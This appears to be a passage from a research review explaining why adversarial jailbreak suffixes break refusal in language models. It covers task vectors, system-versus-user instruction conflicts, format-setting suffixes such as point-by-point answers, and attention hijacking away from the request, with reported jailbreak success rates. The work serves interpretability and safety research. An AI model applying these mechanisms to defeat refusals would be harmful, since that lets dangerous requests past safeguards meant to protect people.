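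Models can blend two tasks without being trained on prompts that mix them. Xiong and colleagues trained a small, 86-million-parameter GPT-2 model to return the character at a given position in a string, and each training prompt contained examples for only one position. When they tested it on prompts where half the examples returned the second character and half the sixth, the model gave each answer a probability of about one half. Among Qwen-1.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the larger ones generally handled more tasks at once, and their output probabilities matched the mix of examples more closely, so blending does not seem to be a weakness of small models.

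The blend mostly disappears after the first token, when the model tends to continue with a single task. Xiong and colleagues call this generation collapse. For example, if the answer to "91 + 83" begins with "cent", the rest will probably be in French. A reply that does only one task is therefore weak evidence that the model represented only one.

### Inserting a mixture of task vectors

Xiong and colleagues also extracted task vectors from Llama 3 8B using prompts that mixed examples of different tasks. When a prompt mixed two tasks, its vector lay roughly on the line between the two single-task vectors. When a prompt mixed three tasks in equal shares, its vector lay near the middle of the three single-task vectors. They observed these positions in a two-dimensional projection chosen to separate the tasks, so the vectors could still differ in ways the projection doesn't show.

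To test whether such a mixture causes the blended answers, they made one themselves:

$$V_\lambda = \lambda V_1 + (1-\lambda) V_2.$$

In one experiment, $V_1$ was the vector for copying the first of two numbers and $V_2$ the vector for copying the second. For the input "37@52 =", the correct answer is 37 for the first task and 52 for the second. With $\lambda = 0.75$, the inserted vector $V_\lambda$ is three parts "copy the first" to one part "copy the second". The researchers inserted $V_\lambda$ while the model processed 100 new inputs, and compared the results with those from prompts in which a share $\lambda$ of the examples came from the first task.

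With the inserted mixture, both answers could again have substantial probability at once, and the balance shifted as $\lambda$ changed. The same happened when the model translated numbers into German and Italian, and the two correct translations were usually the most likely outputs. But the inserted mixtures gave irrelevant outputs more probability than mixed prompts did, and the probabilities followed $\lambda$ less closely. Xiong and colleagues conclude that mixing task vectors is enough to produce blended answers but does not fully explain them. One likely reason is that later layers can still attend to the examples in a mixed prompt.

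### Blending as uncertainty about the task

A model might blend tasks because the prompt doesn't make clear which one it calls for. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* tests this idea in small transformers trained from scratch. In one experiment, each sequence was a series of rolls from one of three loaded dice, and the model had to predict the next roll without being told which die was used.

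The best prediction weights each die by its probability given the rolls so far. Take a simpler case with two equally likely dice, where die A rolls a six half the time and die B one time in six. After a single six, the probability of A is 3/4 and that of B is 1/4. The chance of another six is then

$$\tfrac{3}{4}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4}\cdot\tfrac{1}{6} \approx 0.42.$$

The activations in the middle layers closely followed this rule. Apart from components for the position and the current token, they were close to a weighted average of the task vectors for the dice, with weights near the correct probabilities. When the researchers replaced these weights with random ones, the predictions moved towards those implied by the new weights, and the KL divergence between the two fell from 0.11 to 0.03.

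The evidence from a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, is only observational. In the same paper, the model received lists of statements, each list from one of three personas. As a list grew from 0 to 128 statements, the weight on its persona in the activations rose from 1/3 to 0.95.

Wang and colleagues found that a function vector is close to a weighted sum over examples, which also points to blending. They traced much of the weighting to the examples' keys, the vectors that an attention head compares with its query to distribute attention. When they gave ambiguous examples the keys of unambiguous ones, the heads no longer gave more weight to the unambiguous examples. This account doesn't require a mechanism that suppresses the rival examples.

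### One wrong example among several

*Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) studies prompts where all the examples agree except one. In the main task, the model has to infer a hidden arithmetic operation. If "?" stands for addition, for instance, changing "2 ? 3 = 5" to "2 ? 3 = 6" turns that example into one of multiplication. In the other task, the model has to map invented words to real ones. The study used four open models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Without examples, these models could only guess at the answers.

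A single wrong example out of eight lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by up to 58. If the model weighted each example equally, the drop would be small. The size of the drop depended partly on the wrong example's position. Most of the new errors followed the wrong rule, including 81% of those in Qwen3-4B and 71% in Llama-3.2-3B on the arithmetic task.

Jiao and colleagues then looked for the two rules inside the model. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the activations, detected both rules most clearly in the early to middle layers. The logit lens, which converts a layer's activations into token probabilities, showed almost no probability for either rule until the late layers. With clean examples, the correct operation reached a probability of 0.53 at the latest layer shown, and the wrong one stayed at zero. With one wrong example, the correct operation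 reached 0.39 and the wrong one 0.22, so the model still gave the wrong rule some probability even though that rule usually lost.

The researchers divided the process into the creation of a conflict and its resolution, and looked for attention heads involved in each. They call the heads that create the conflict vulnerability heads. For each head and each example position $p$, they multiplied the average attention to that example, $A^{(p)}$, by the relative change in the head's output when the example was wrong:

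$$\text{vulnerability} = A^{(p)} \cdot \frac{\lVert o_{\text{corrupt}}^{(p)} - o_{\text{clean}} \rVert}{\lVert o_{\text{clean}} \rVert}.$$

Heads with high scores were mostly in the early to middle layers. To study how the model resolves the conflict, the researchers measured how much each head's output directly favoured the correct operation over the wrong one. A head's susceptibility is how much this margin drops when one example is wrong. The most susceptible heads were mostly in the late layers.

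Neither score shows that a head causes errors, so Jiao and colleagues removed the top heads of each kind and measured accuracy on prompts with one wrong example. These are the relative changes in accuracy on the arithmetic task after they removed ten heads:

| Model | Vulnerability heads | Susceptible heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | +8.5% | +8.2% | −4.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | +1.6% | +1.9% | −4.2% |
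| Llama-3.2-3B | +8.2% | +1.3% | −4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +2.0% | +1.4% | −4.9% |

Removing the selected heads raised accuracy and removing random ones lowered it, which supports a causal role for the selected heads. But most gains were small, and some were within the margin of error. Only two of the 24 combinations of model, kind of head and number of heads raised accuracy by more than 10%, so other components probably account for much of the conflict between the two tasks.

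The susceptible heads seem more general than the vulnerability heads. In Qwen3-4B, ten of the top 20 susceptible heads were the same for both tasks, compared with four of the top 20 vulnerability heads. However, the scores only identify late heads whose support shifts towards the wrong answer, not a component that compares the two rules and rejects one.

### Conflicting instructions

Results about tasks set by examples may not apply to tasks set by instructions, because Davidson and colleagues found that the two work mostly through different attention heads. Adding both kinds of vector at once caused no apparent interference, but both vectors set the same task.

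A model given conflicting instructions can blend them or mostly follow one. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five small to mid-sized models a system prompt with two opposing personas of equal authority, such as a risk-seeking and a risk-averse one. A language model classified 45% of the replies as dominated by one persona, 30% as compromises, 23% as separate answers for each persona and 2% as refusals. Of the compromises, 35% leaned towards one persona.

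When asked directly whether the two personas were compatible, the models raised the conflict in 96% of replies, but they mentioned it in only half of their replies to ordinary tasks. Lee and colleagues also found that presenting the personas side by side led to more separate answers, while merging their traits into one description made one persona dominate more often.

Most other studies use instructions that exclude each other, so a compromise counts as a failure. In *Control Illusion* (2025), Geng, Li and colleagues put one constraint in the system prompt, such as writing at least ten sentences, and a conflicting one in the user's message, such as writing fewer than five. Six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, followed single constraints 74.8 to 90.8% of the time. When constraints conflicted, the models followed the system's and not the user's in only 9.6 to 45.8% of cases on average.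 They also tended to follow certain constraints whether the system or the user gave them, so a reply that obeys the system prompt may only reflect this bias.

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, separated these effects with 41 pairs of conflicting constraints on format, language and style. They measured how often a model followed the system's instruction in a conflict. They then subtracted how often it resolved the same conflict in that instruction's favour when both instructions came in the user's message. A positive difference means that placing an instruction in the system prompt gives it extra weight. The eight models split into three patterns:

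| Pattern | Model | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt adds weight | Gemma-4-31B | +0.45 |
| | GPT-OSS-20B | +0.20 |
| | Gemma-4-E4B | +0.19 |
| Little or no effect | Gemma-3-27B | +0.02 |
| | Gemma-4-E2B | −0.03 |
| System prompt reduces weight | Qwen2.5-7B | −0.15 |
| | Llama-3.3-70B | −0.26 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | −0.29 |

All eight models followed single instructions at least 94% of the time, so the differences do not come from an inability to follow instructions. Gemma-3-27B's result has a simple explanation, since its chat template has no system role and puts the system text in the user's turn. Within the Gemma 4 family, the system prompt had more influence on larger models, but the Llama-3.3-70B result shows that size alone does not ensure this.

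### Reading the winner from the activations

Llama-3.1-8B followed the system's instruction in only 10% of conflicts, so it might not have represented that instruction as competing with another. Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested this by training linear probes on the residual stream at the last token of the prompt. The best probe predicted which instruction the model would follow with a balanced accuracy of 0.97, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

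Much of the probe's score could come from the prompt's surface features, because the user almost always wins some conflicts. A classifier given only the conflict, which side made which demand and how each side phrased it scored 0.80. The probe, which used the model's activations, scored 17 percentage points higher. Probes on Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-OSS-20B beat the same kind of baseline by 20 and 16 points.

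The signal is less general than these figures suggest. Probes trained on one category of conflict and tested on others had an average accuracy of 0.50 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.56 on GPT-OSS-20B, close to guessing. If the models had a single internal variable for "the system wins", the probes should have transferred better.

Zeng (2025) also could read the outcome of a conflict with probes in Llama-3.1-8B, using an expanded version of Geng and colleagues' prompts. *Who is In Charge?* compares system-user conflicts with social ones, where a prompt attributes one constraint to, for example, a chief executive or most professionals, and the other to someone with less standing. The probe directions for social conflicts resembled one another but differed clearly from those for system-user conflicts.

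Zeng also estimated how much each constraint's tokens contributed, through attention, to the first word of the reply. In system-user conflicts, the system's constraint contributed at least as much as the user's in only 6.5% of prompts. When a majority backed one constraint, that constraint contributed at least as much as the other in 71.0% of prompts. In 25.6% of the system-user prompts, the two constraints pushed the first word in opposite directions, so both can affect the output at once, even when the user's constraint has much more influence.

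### Steering the outcome

A readable signal need not affect the reply. To test this, Balp-Straffon and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B on four conflicts: JSON or plain text, bulleted or numbered lists, past or present tense, and opening with "Hello" or "Greetings". They trained a probe for each conflict at layer 12, averaged the four probe directions into one vector $v$ of length one, and added it to the residual stream $h$ during generation:

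$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

At $\alpha = 7$, compliance with the system prompt rose from 0.132 to 0.530, excluding replies that had broken down into repetition or similar faults. At $\alpha = 5$, the average of the four directions gave a compliance of 0.395, compared with 0.11 to 0.26 for the directions used separately. The direction that best separated the two outcomes reached only 0.156 when used for steering, so a probe's accuracy is a poor predictor of whether its direction controls behaviour.

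It's unclear how far the vector represents the system's authority. On the list and greeting conflicts, it worked whichever of the two formats the system requested, which a simple push towards one format could not explain. On the JSON and tense conflicts, it worked in only one direction. Compliance reached 0.85 when the system asked for plain text and the user for JSON, but stayed near zero in the reverse case. This suggests that the vector also pushes towards plain text. The results are also somewhat uncertain because the automatic scoring counted a future-tense reply as present tense at $\alpha = 5$.

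Zeng's earlier attempt to steer the same model did not make it favour the system's instruction over the user's. The model readily followed a constraint backed by a majority, so Zeng took the average activation in conflicts where a majority backed one constraint and subtracted the average in system-user conflicts. Zeng then added the difference to the model's activations to try to give the system's instruction the same force. In one test, the system's instruction was to use the word "like" at least ten times and the user's was to use it fewer than two times. The steered reply used it 20 times. When the two instructions were swapped, the steered reply used it 339 times, although the system's instruction now set the lower limit.

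Zeng concludes that the vector strengthens instruction following regardless of who gives the instruction, but the evidence is a few case studies, and random vectors of the same length sometimes had similar effects. The reply with 339 uses was little more than one repeated phrase, so the vector may have pushed the model towards a particular kind of text rather than towards following instructions. Zeng's result may differ from the 2026 result because the researchers built their vectors differently. Zeng's vector captures the difference between two kinds of conflict, whereas Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained their probes to separate the possible outcomes of the same conflict.

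### Blending, winner-takes-all or a separate choice

Blending has the strongest support, at least for tasks set by examples and before the model writes its first token. In both Llama 3 8B and small transformers, interventions that changed the mixture inside the model shifted its answers to match. The evidence for winner-takes-all comes mainly from finished replies, where the model must produce one word at a time and often use one of two mutually exclusive formats. The task that the reply doesn't follow usually remains detectable inside the model, as the wrong rule did in the study of conflicting examples.

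Some evidence supports a separate choice between instructions, but it points more to several conflict-specific signals than to one general switch. The causal result comes from one model and four conflicts, and the vector failed in one direction on two of them.

If suffixes work through the same kind of competition, a suffix might only need to shift the balance between the request and the refusal before the first token, without erasing either, since the model tends to continue with whichever task it has started. A jailbroken model could then still represent the request as harmful. But in these experiments both tasks were set in the prompt, whereas a refusal usually comes from the model's training rather than from an instruction in the prompt. Balp-Straffon and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to conflicts over safety.

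## The view that the suffix supplies a task of its own

When a prompt ends with "answer in German", that instruction changes what the model does with everything before it. An adversarial suffix might work in the same way, even though people can't read it. On this view, the suffix sets a task inside the model, and that task competes with refusal and overrides it. A suffix could supply a task in three ways that lead to different replies, so the view needs to be stated more exactly.

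### Three versions of the hypothesis

The suffix could set a complete task of its own, and the model would do that task and ignore the user's request.

A jailbreak suffix could replace refusal as the task the model performs on a request. Hendel and colleagues describe a task vector as a setting $\theta$ that the model applies to an input $x$. A harmful request normally leads to a setting that amounts to "decline this". The suffix would supply a different setting, "answer this", while $x$ would still come from the request.

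The suffix could instead add a task that concerns only the form of the answer, such as opening with agreement and using numbered steps. Such a task doesn't involve refusal, so it produces a harmful answer only if the model can't both follow the format and refuse.

Harmless requests help to separate the three versions. The model would answer these requests anyway, so a change in the reply points to something else that the suffix does:

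| What the suffix does | Reply to a harmful request | Reply to a harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces the request | Unrelated to the request | Unrelated to the request |
| Replaces refusal | An ordinary answer | Little or no change |
| Adds a format | An answer in that format | An answer in that format |

### Whether an unreadable string can set a task

All three versions assume that a string can work as an instruction without making sense to people, and there is good evidence for this from harmless prompts. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) replaced ordinary prompts with unintelligible ones that led models to behave in much the same way, and the replacements also worked on other models. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025), models answered plain questions about passages that a search had turned into unreadable strings,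 keeping 82.0% of their original accuracy on one set of questions and 61.6% on another. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) shows that a search can also find a suffix that largely reproduces the effect of a steering vector for writing in German.

Such strings may also have more meaning than they appear to. *Evil twins are not that evil* (Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues, 2024) studied machine-generated prompts for six language models. The last token was often intelligible and strongly affected the output, and human experts could reliably identify the most influential tokens afterwards. An adversarial suffix could therefore set a task, but these studies don't show that jailbreaks depend on this.

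### Why the suffix does not replace the request

The first version fails as it stands because a successful jailbreak still answers the request, which is partly a matter of definition. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) explains that the HarmBench classifier, a common judge, checks whether a reply is both harmful and relevant to the original request. A harmful reply about something else would not count as a successful jailbreak.

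But the definition doesn't explain why suffixes so often pass this kind of test. A universal suffix is the same string for every request, so it can't contain the details that make one answer different from another. When it gets relevant answers to many requests, the model must still be taking those details from the requests. This is visible in some replies. *A Closer Look at Adversarial Suffix Learning for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2025) describes suffixes that made the model answer every question in the same format, often by repeating the question and then answering it in steps.

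A suffix sometimes replaces the request, as when one led Qwen2.5-14B to write about Marvel characters and fitness tips, but the jailbreak then fails. A hypothesis about successful jailbreaks has to be that the request stays in place and the suffix changes what the model does with it.

### Suffixes learned from harmless answers

The best evidence that a suffix can break refusal by setting a task comes from suffixes made without any harmful text. In *Unleashing the Unseen*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) took 1,000 harmless prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions. They had Llama 2 7B answer these in verse and, separately, in a point-by-point format, and used GPT-4 to filter out anything harmful or poorly written. For each format, they then searched for one suffix that, when added to the plain prompts, made a model give the formatted answers. This search used whole answers as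 its target, whereas GCG targets only the opening words of a reply.

They tested each suffix on 500 harmless prompts to see whether it produced its format, and on 520 harmful requests from AdvBench. GPT-4-turbo judged the responses to both sets. On Llama 2 7B, the point-by-point suffix produced its format on 87.0% of the harmless prompts and got harmful answers to 67.8% of the harmful requests. The poem suffix produced its format on 88.4% of the harmless prompts but got no harmful answers.

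The point-by-point result shows that a suffix can break refusal even if it was found without using harmful requests or refusals. The poem result shows that setting a task isn't enough to break refusal. Both suffixes controlled the reply about equally well when there was nothing to refuse, so the difference can't simply be that one set its task more strongly. It must come from which task the suffix sets or from some other difference between the two.

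Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiment with suffixes made of free vectors, which take the place of token embeddings and need not correspond to any real token. These are easier to optimise, but only someone who controls the model's internal inputs can use them. The format figures here come from checks by hand:

| Model | Verse on harmless prompts | Harmful answers, poem suffix | Points on harmless prompts | Harmful answers, point-by-point suffix |
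|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 94.2% | 3.8% | 98.4% | 99.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 83.8% | 5.4% | 94.6% | 93.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 92.8% | 89.0% | 98.6% | 98.1% |
| Vicuna 7B | 94.6% | 91.8% | 97.8% | 98.4% |

The contrast between the formats holds on the two Llama models and almost disappears on Mistral and Vicuna, which have weaker safety training. Mistral and Vicuna refuse less to begin with, so they might have given some of the harmful answers without the suffix. Almost any added task may also be enough to displace a weak tendency to refuse. The poems these two models wrote were less harmful than their point-by-point answers, with average scores of 3.58 for Mistral and 3.38 for Vicuna on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with more than 4.9 for the point-by-point answers.

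Each figure in the table comes from the single suffix that did best in the search, so the contrast could be an accident of two particular strings. A further experiment makes this unlikely. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on the formatted answers and then sent them harmful requests with no suffix. Before fine-tuning, neither Llama 2 7B nor GPT-4o gave any harmful answers. After training on verse, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 14.2% of the requests and GPT-4o to 4.9%. Training on point-by-point answers instead led to 80.4% and 72.7%, and training on ordinary harmless answers led to 20.2% and 0.5%. The difference between the formats therefore does not depend on how a suffix encodes them.

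### Measuring the influence of the prompt and the suffix

To explain the contrast, Zhao and colleagues compared the model's last hidden state in three runs, where the input was the prompt alone ($H_p$), the suffix alone ($H_s$) or the two together ($H_{p+s}$). The model computes the first word of its reply from this vector. They measured similarity with the Pearson correlation coefficient,

$$\mathrm{PCC}(X,Y) = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(X,Y)}{\sigma_X\,\sigma_Y},$$

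which is 1 when two vectors rise and fall together across their components and 0 when they have no linear relation. Suppose that $H_s$ is (1, 2, 3), $H_p$ is (3, 1, 2) and $H_{p+s}$ is (1, 2, 6). The combined state then has a correlation of 0.94 with the suffix's state and −0.19 with the prompt's, and Zhao and colleagues would conclude that the suffix had more influence.

A meaningless suffix, a row of exclamation marks, had a correlation near zero with the combined state. With the poem suffix on Llama 2 7B, the combined state correlated at 0.95 with the state for the harmful prompt alone. With the point-by-point suffix, it was closer to the suffix's state, with a correlation of 0.78. Zhao and colleagues think this explains why only the point-by-point suffix led to harmful answers.

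This explanation is close to circular. Llama 2 refused the harmful prompts with and without the poem suffix, and two runs that both lead to "I cannot" will end in similar states, whatever the suffix did along the way. The measure does show that the outcome is largely settled before the first word, and that the poem suffix barely changed the model's state at that point. So the verse task and the refusal probably didn't have equal influence on the model until the last moment.

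The measure also can't show that a suffix has overridden the request. If every successful reply starts with "Sure", the state behind that first word will be much the same for every request. The request can still determine the rest of the reply, because the model still attends to it when producing each new word. A correlation with the suffix's state doesn't identify what the suffix contributes either, because a suffix that set a task and one that merely cancelled the refusal signal could both score highly.

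### Styles in jailbreak suffixes

Zhao and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse. They learned suffixes from 1,000 harmful requests with harmful answers, then added these suffixes to harmless prompts and read the replies. If the suffixes only replaced refusal, these replies should have looked normal.

Several suffixes instead imposed a recognisable style. One made the replies resemble basic programming, and another made them repeat phrases or whole sentences. A suffix of ordinary tokens produced bullet points on 78.6% of the harmless prompts and got harmful answers to 77.8% of the harmful requests on Llama 2 7B. It behaved almost the same as the suffix learned from harmless point-by-point answers, although the training data were entirely different. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the search led to bullet points because many harmful requests involve step-by-step instructions.

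That explanation also limits the result. The search rewarded suffixes for reproducing whole answers, so it could have picked up the answers' style whether or not that style helped to break refusal. GCG doesn't train on whole answers, and its suffixes may not have this style. The suffixes in *A Closer Look at Adversarial Suffix Learning for Jailbreaking LLMs* have a similar problem, because their training objective was designed to encourage the wording of a format.

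The researchers also identified the styles by reading replies and looking for patterns, and they acknowledge that not every suffix had a visible one. A storytelling suffix got harmful answers to 93.5% of the harmful requests but produced stories on only 24 to 29% of the harmless prompts. The poem suffix had a strong style but left refusal intact. These two results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the visible format is always what breaks refusal.

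### Why some formats might break refusal

A model can refuse in numbered points or in verse, so the claim that refusal can't coexist with a format is too strong if taken literally. A reply can also start by agreeing and still refuse. Some of the GCG suffixes that Ben-Tov and colleagues tested led to replies that offered help and then declined. A GCG suffix also contributes more than the opening of the reply. When the researchers supplied an affirmative opening and blocked attention from the template tokens to the suffix, more than 60% of the jailbreaks failed for most suffixes.

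A weaker but more plausible claim is that models may have learned that certain formats go with helpful answers and seldom with refusals, so pushing a model towards such a format also pushes it away from refusing. Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025), in *When Style Breaks Safety*, tested this with formats requested in plain language. They took 2,134 harmful requests from seven benchmarks and removed the words that specify a kind of response, such as "create a list of". Of 36 models, 32 gave harmful answers more often when those words were present. In the OLMo models, whose training data are public, the wording that increased harmful answers was also more common in the instruction data.

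The comparison is imperfect because removing the style words also removes the instruction, leaving "healthy snacks" with no request. But Xiao and colleagues found the same effect in a separate experiment with synthetic styles. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on harmless instructions in different styles. Training on lists weakened refusal the most, including for harmful requests in other styles, while training on poems weakened it mainly when the harmful request was also for a poem. This agrees with the contrast between poems and points in the 2024 experiments.

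Plain requests for a format had little effect on Llama and Gemma models, and sometimes made them refuse more. But the learned point-by-point suffix succeeded on 67.8% of harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, so it probably works as more than a request for a list.

Researchers can also inject a format directly into the activations. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong and colleagues used only harmless prompts to compute the average difference between a model's activations with and without an instruction to answer in JSON, a data format. They then added this vector to the residual stream. On Llama 2 7B, it raised valid JSON from 61% to 74% on a test of harmless prompts, and harmful answers from 0% to 11.5% on 400 HarmBench requests. The vector changed the model's predictions most in the first few words of the reply, where a refusal would normally begin. This is close to what the format version predicts,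 with a task vector in place of a suffix, but the effect is much smaller than that of the point-by-point suffix.

The size of the effect may depend on how the injected vector aligns with the model's refusal direction. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models of 3 to 32 billion parameters towards traits such as sycophancy and openness, then sent them harmful requests with a simple hand-written jailbreak. In every model except the smallest, the more a vector pointed against the refusal direction, the more it raised the jailbreak's success rate, with correlations between −0.92 and −0.95. Removing the part of each vector along the refusal direction reduced the effect.

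A point-by-point task might therefore break refusal because its representation happens to point away from refusal, while a poem's does not. If so, the task and the loss of refusal are two effects of the same suffix, and the format need not be incompatible with refusing. Measuring how much the representations of Zhao and colleagues' two suffixes overlap with that of refusal would be a simple test.

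### What the hypothesis predicts

If a suffix sets a task in the way that examples and instructions do, a function vector extracted from prompts with the suffix should also work in prompts without it. If the suffix replaces refusal, the vector should make the model answer new harmful requests and leave its responses to harmless ones mostly unchanged. If the suffix adds a format, the format should appear in responses to both. A vector that only made the model answer harmful requests would be weak evidence for a task, because removing the refusal direction has the same effect.

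The extraction would need some changes. Davidson and colleagues compared instructions with uninformative text, but the natural comparison for a jailbreak would be a suffix that fails. Their score for each head also uses the probability of a single correct answer. A harmful request doesn't have one, so researchers would have to use something like the probability that the reply begins with a refusal.

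The hypothesis also predicts that removing function-vector heads will stop the attack and restore refusal. The result would be ambiguous if removing random heads had the same effect, or if the model could no longer refuse the request without the suffix. Davidson and colleagues found mostly different heads for examples and instructions, so a negative result with heads chosen from examples would not rule out a task set through the instruction heads.

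No published study appears to have run either test on an adversarial suffix, though some experiments come close to testing the first prediction. In their patching experiment, Ben-Tov and colleagues copied activations from successful jailbreaks into failed ones, and most of the failed ones then succeeded. But both prompts in each pair contained the same request, so the copied activations could have carried information about that request as well as a general task. A test of the hypothesis would copy the activations into a prompt with a different request.

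*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) does report some transfer between different jailbreaks. It computed a vector for each class of jailbreak in four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and found that most pairs had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. Subtracting the vector for one class also made other classes less successful, most clearly in Qwen 14B. Different jailbreaks therefore have something in common inside the model, but it could be a weaker refusal signal rather than a shared task.

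In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence of what a suffix adds. They built vectors for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts by having language models write stories about each side and subtracting one side's average activations from the other's. They then measured which concepts changed most at the last template token when they added a suffix from a faster variant of GCG. Most of the largest changes were towards concepts such as generating harmful content and disclosing secrets. But in Qwen3-8B, one of the three largest was towards fulfilling a request written in cipher, which looks more like a task.

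Steering against the shifted concepts reduced the average harmfulness score from 0.527 to 0.079 in Qwen3-8B and from 0.340 to 0.201 in Llama-3.1-8B. Random vectors of matching size reduced it to 0.377 and 0.332, so part of the effect in Qwen came from disturbing the activations in any direction. The concepts have a causal effect, but Scherbakov and colleagues chose them for their relevance to AI safety, so a suffix that set an ordinary task, such as answering in steps, might have no close match among them. They also caution that a strong reading for one concept can come from a related one.

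*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) comes closest to testing the prediction about heads. Removing selected attention heads made a model comply with fewer jailbreak prompts and mostly preserved its behaviour on harmless ones, whereas scaling the heads' output had weak and inconsistent effects. The most effective selection method chose heads whose output changed most in size, which doesn't show whether they carry tasks. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) also reduced jailbreak success by removing heads that support continuing a text. To test the task hypothesis, researchers would need to score the heads from either study by how well their outputs trigger ordinary tasks.

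## The view that the suffix draws attention away from the request

A simpler explanation than the task view is that an adversarial suffix draws attention away from the request. Each attention head has a fixed amount of attention to distribute, so the more the suffix receives, the less is left for the request. If the heads that normally trigger refusal no longer attend to the harmful words, the model may answer as though the request were harmless. Researchers call this attention hijacking. It has more direct evidence than the task view, because several groups have measured attention in models during successful jailbreaks.

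### One suffix in a small model

Arditi and colleagues reported early evidence for this view in 2024. They found a suffix that made Qwen 1.8B answer harmful requests and tested it on 128 requests that the model normally refused. They ran each request alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The random suffixes were a control, since any text after a request could change the activations. They also ran 128 harmless instructions for comparison.

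At the last token of each prompt, the cosine similarity between the residual stream and the refusal direction was very high for the harmful requests alone and stayed high with a random suffix. With the adversarial suffix, it fell to about the level of the harmless instructions.

To find the source of the drop, they projected each attention head's output onto the refusal direction, which measures how much the head adds directly to the refusal signal. The eight heads that added the most on harmful requests normally attended to the request. With the adversarial suffix, their attention moved to the suffix, and they added far less to the refusal signal than with a random suffix.

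The experiment shows that the two changes occur together, but not that one causes the other, because the researchers did not alter the attention directly. They caution that their analysis covers only one model and one suffix. The projection also leaves out indirect effects, such as when a head's output leads a later layer to strengthen the refusal signal.

Arditi and colleagues note that earlier research seemed to find the opposite, that suffixes barely change how a model represents harmfulness. The two findings may be compatible. A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, and the suffix comes after the request, so the activations at the request's positions are the same with and without the suffix. Anything the model has computed there about harm is still available. The suffix can only change what later positions, such as the template tokens, take from the request.

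### How a suffix shrinks the request's share

The loss of attention follows from how a head computes its weights. The head gives each position $i$ a score $s_i$ and converts the scores into weights with the softmax function,

$$a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}.$$

The denominator makes the weights sum to one. Let $Z_{\text{prompt}}$ be the sum of $e^{s}$ over the prompt without the suffix, and $Z_{\text{suffix}}$ the sum over the suffix. Adding the suffix raises the denominator, so the weight of every other position shrinks by the factor

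$$w = \frac{Z_{\text{prompt}}}{Z_{\text{prompt}} + Z_{\text{suffix}}}.$$

Srivastava and Panda (2026) prove this as a lemma in *Attention Is Where You Attack*. The factor is the $w$ in the identity $u = w\,u' + b$, where $u'$ is the head's output without the added text and $b$ is what the head copies from that text.

The following numbers are made up to show the size of the effect for one head at the last template token:

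| Part of the prompt | Sum of $e^{s}$ | Share without suffix | Share with suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | 6 | 75% | 30% |
| Rest of the prompt | 2 | 25% | 10% |
| Suffix | 12 | – | 60% |

Here $w$ is 8/20, or 0.4. The request's share falls from 75% to 30% even though its scores haven't changed. Because the formula uses exponentials, modest changes in the suffix's scores have large effects. If every suffix token scored one point higher, the suffix's sum would rise from 12 to about 33, and the request's share would fall to 15%. An optimised suffix can therefore draw much more attention than a random one of the same length.

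The effect on refusal also depends on what the head copies. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that the request would add 2 units to the refusal signal if it had all of the head's attention, and that the rest of the prompt adds nothing. Without the suffix, the head adds 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 units. With a suffix that has no direct effect on refusal, it adds 0.30 × 2 = 0.6. If the suffix would instead subtract 1 unit when given all of the attention, then its 60% share subtracts 0.6, and the head's contribution falls to zero. A suffix can thus weaken refusal by drawing the head's attention away from the request, by supplying content that lowers the refusal signal, or both.

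This arithmetic covers only one head in one layer, so the total effect has to be measured.

Hu, Chen and Ho (*Attention Slipping*, 2025) measured attention to the request during GCG attacks on four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 100 harmful requests from AdvBench. For each head, they divided the attention that the prompt's last token gave to the request during the attack by the attention it gave when the request appeared alone. In the made-up example, this ratio is 30/75 = 0.4. In Gemma2-9B, the median ratio fell from about 0.8 at the start of the search to about 0.3 at the end. The ratio also dropped clearly in the other three models.

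The starting value shows that adding text alone had a fairly small effect, so most of the drop came from the search. The search found suffixes that draw attention even though GCG's objective doesn't directly reward this. However, the median covers all heads in all layers, and many of these heads may be unrelated to refusal.

### Tracing the jailbreak to the template tokens

Ben-Tov and colleagues tested whether jailbreaks depend on this attention. They combined 1,200 suffixes for Gemma2-2B with harmful requests, giving 889,200 combinations, whereas the 2024 analysis used a single suffix.

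Blocking attention from the chat template tokens to the suffix made the model nearly always refuse requests it had answered before, so the jailbreaks needed this attention to work.

In the converse experiment, they used patching to make most of the failed jailbreaks succeed, without changing anything at the positions of the request or the suffix. The information that reaches the template tokens through attention is therefore usually enough to produce the jailbreak, as well as necessary for it.

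The connection also matters after the reply has begun with agreement, because blocking it stopped most jailbreaks even when the researchers supplied that opening. Later words can attend to the template tokens as well as to the opening, so what the suffix added to those tokens can still affect the reply.

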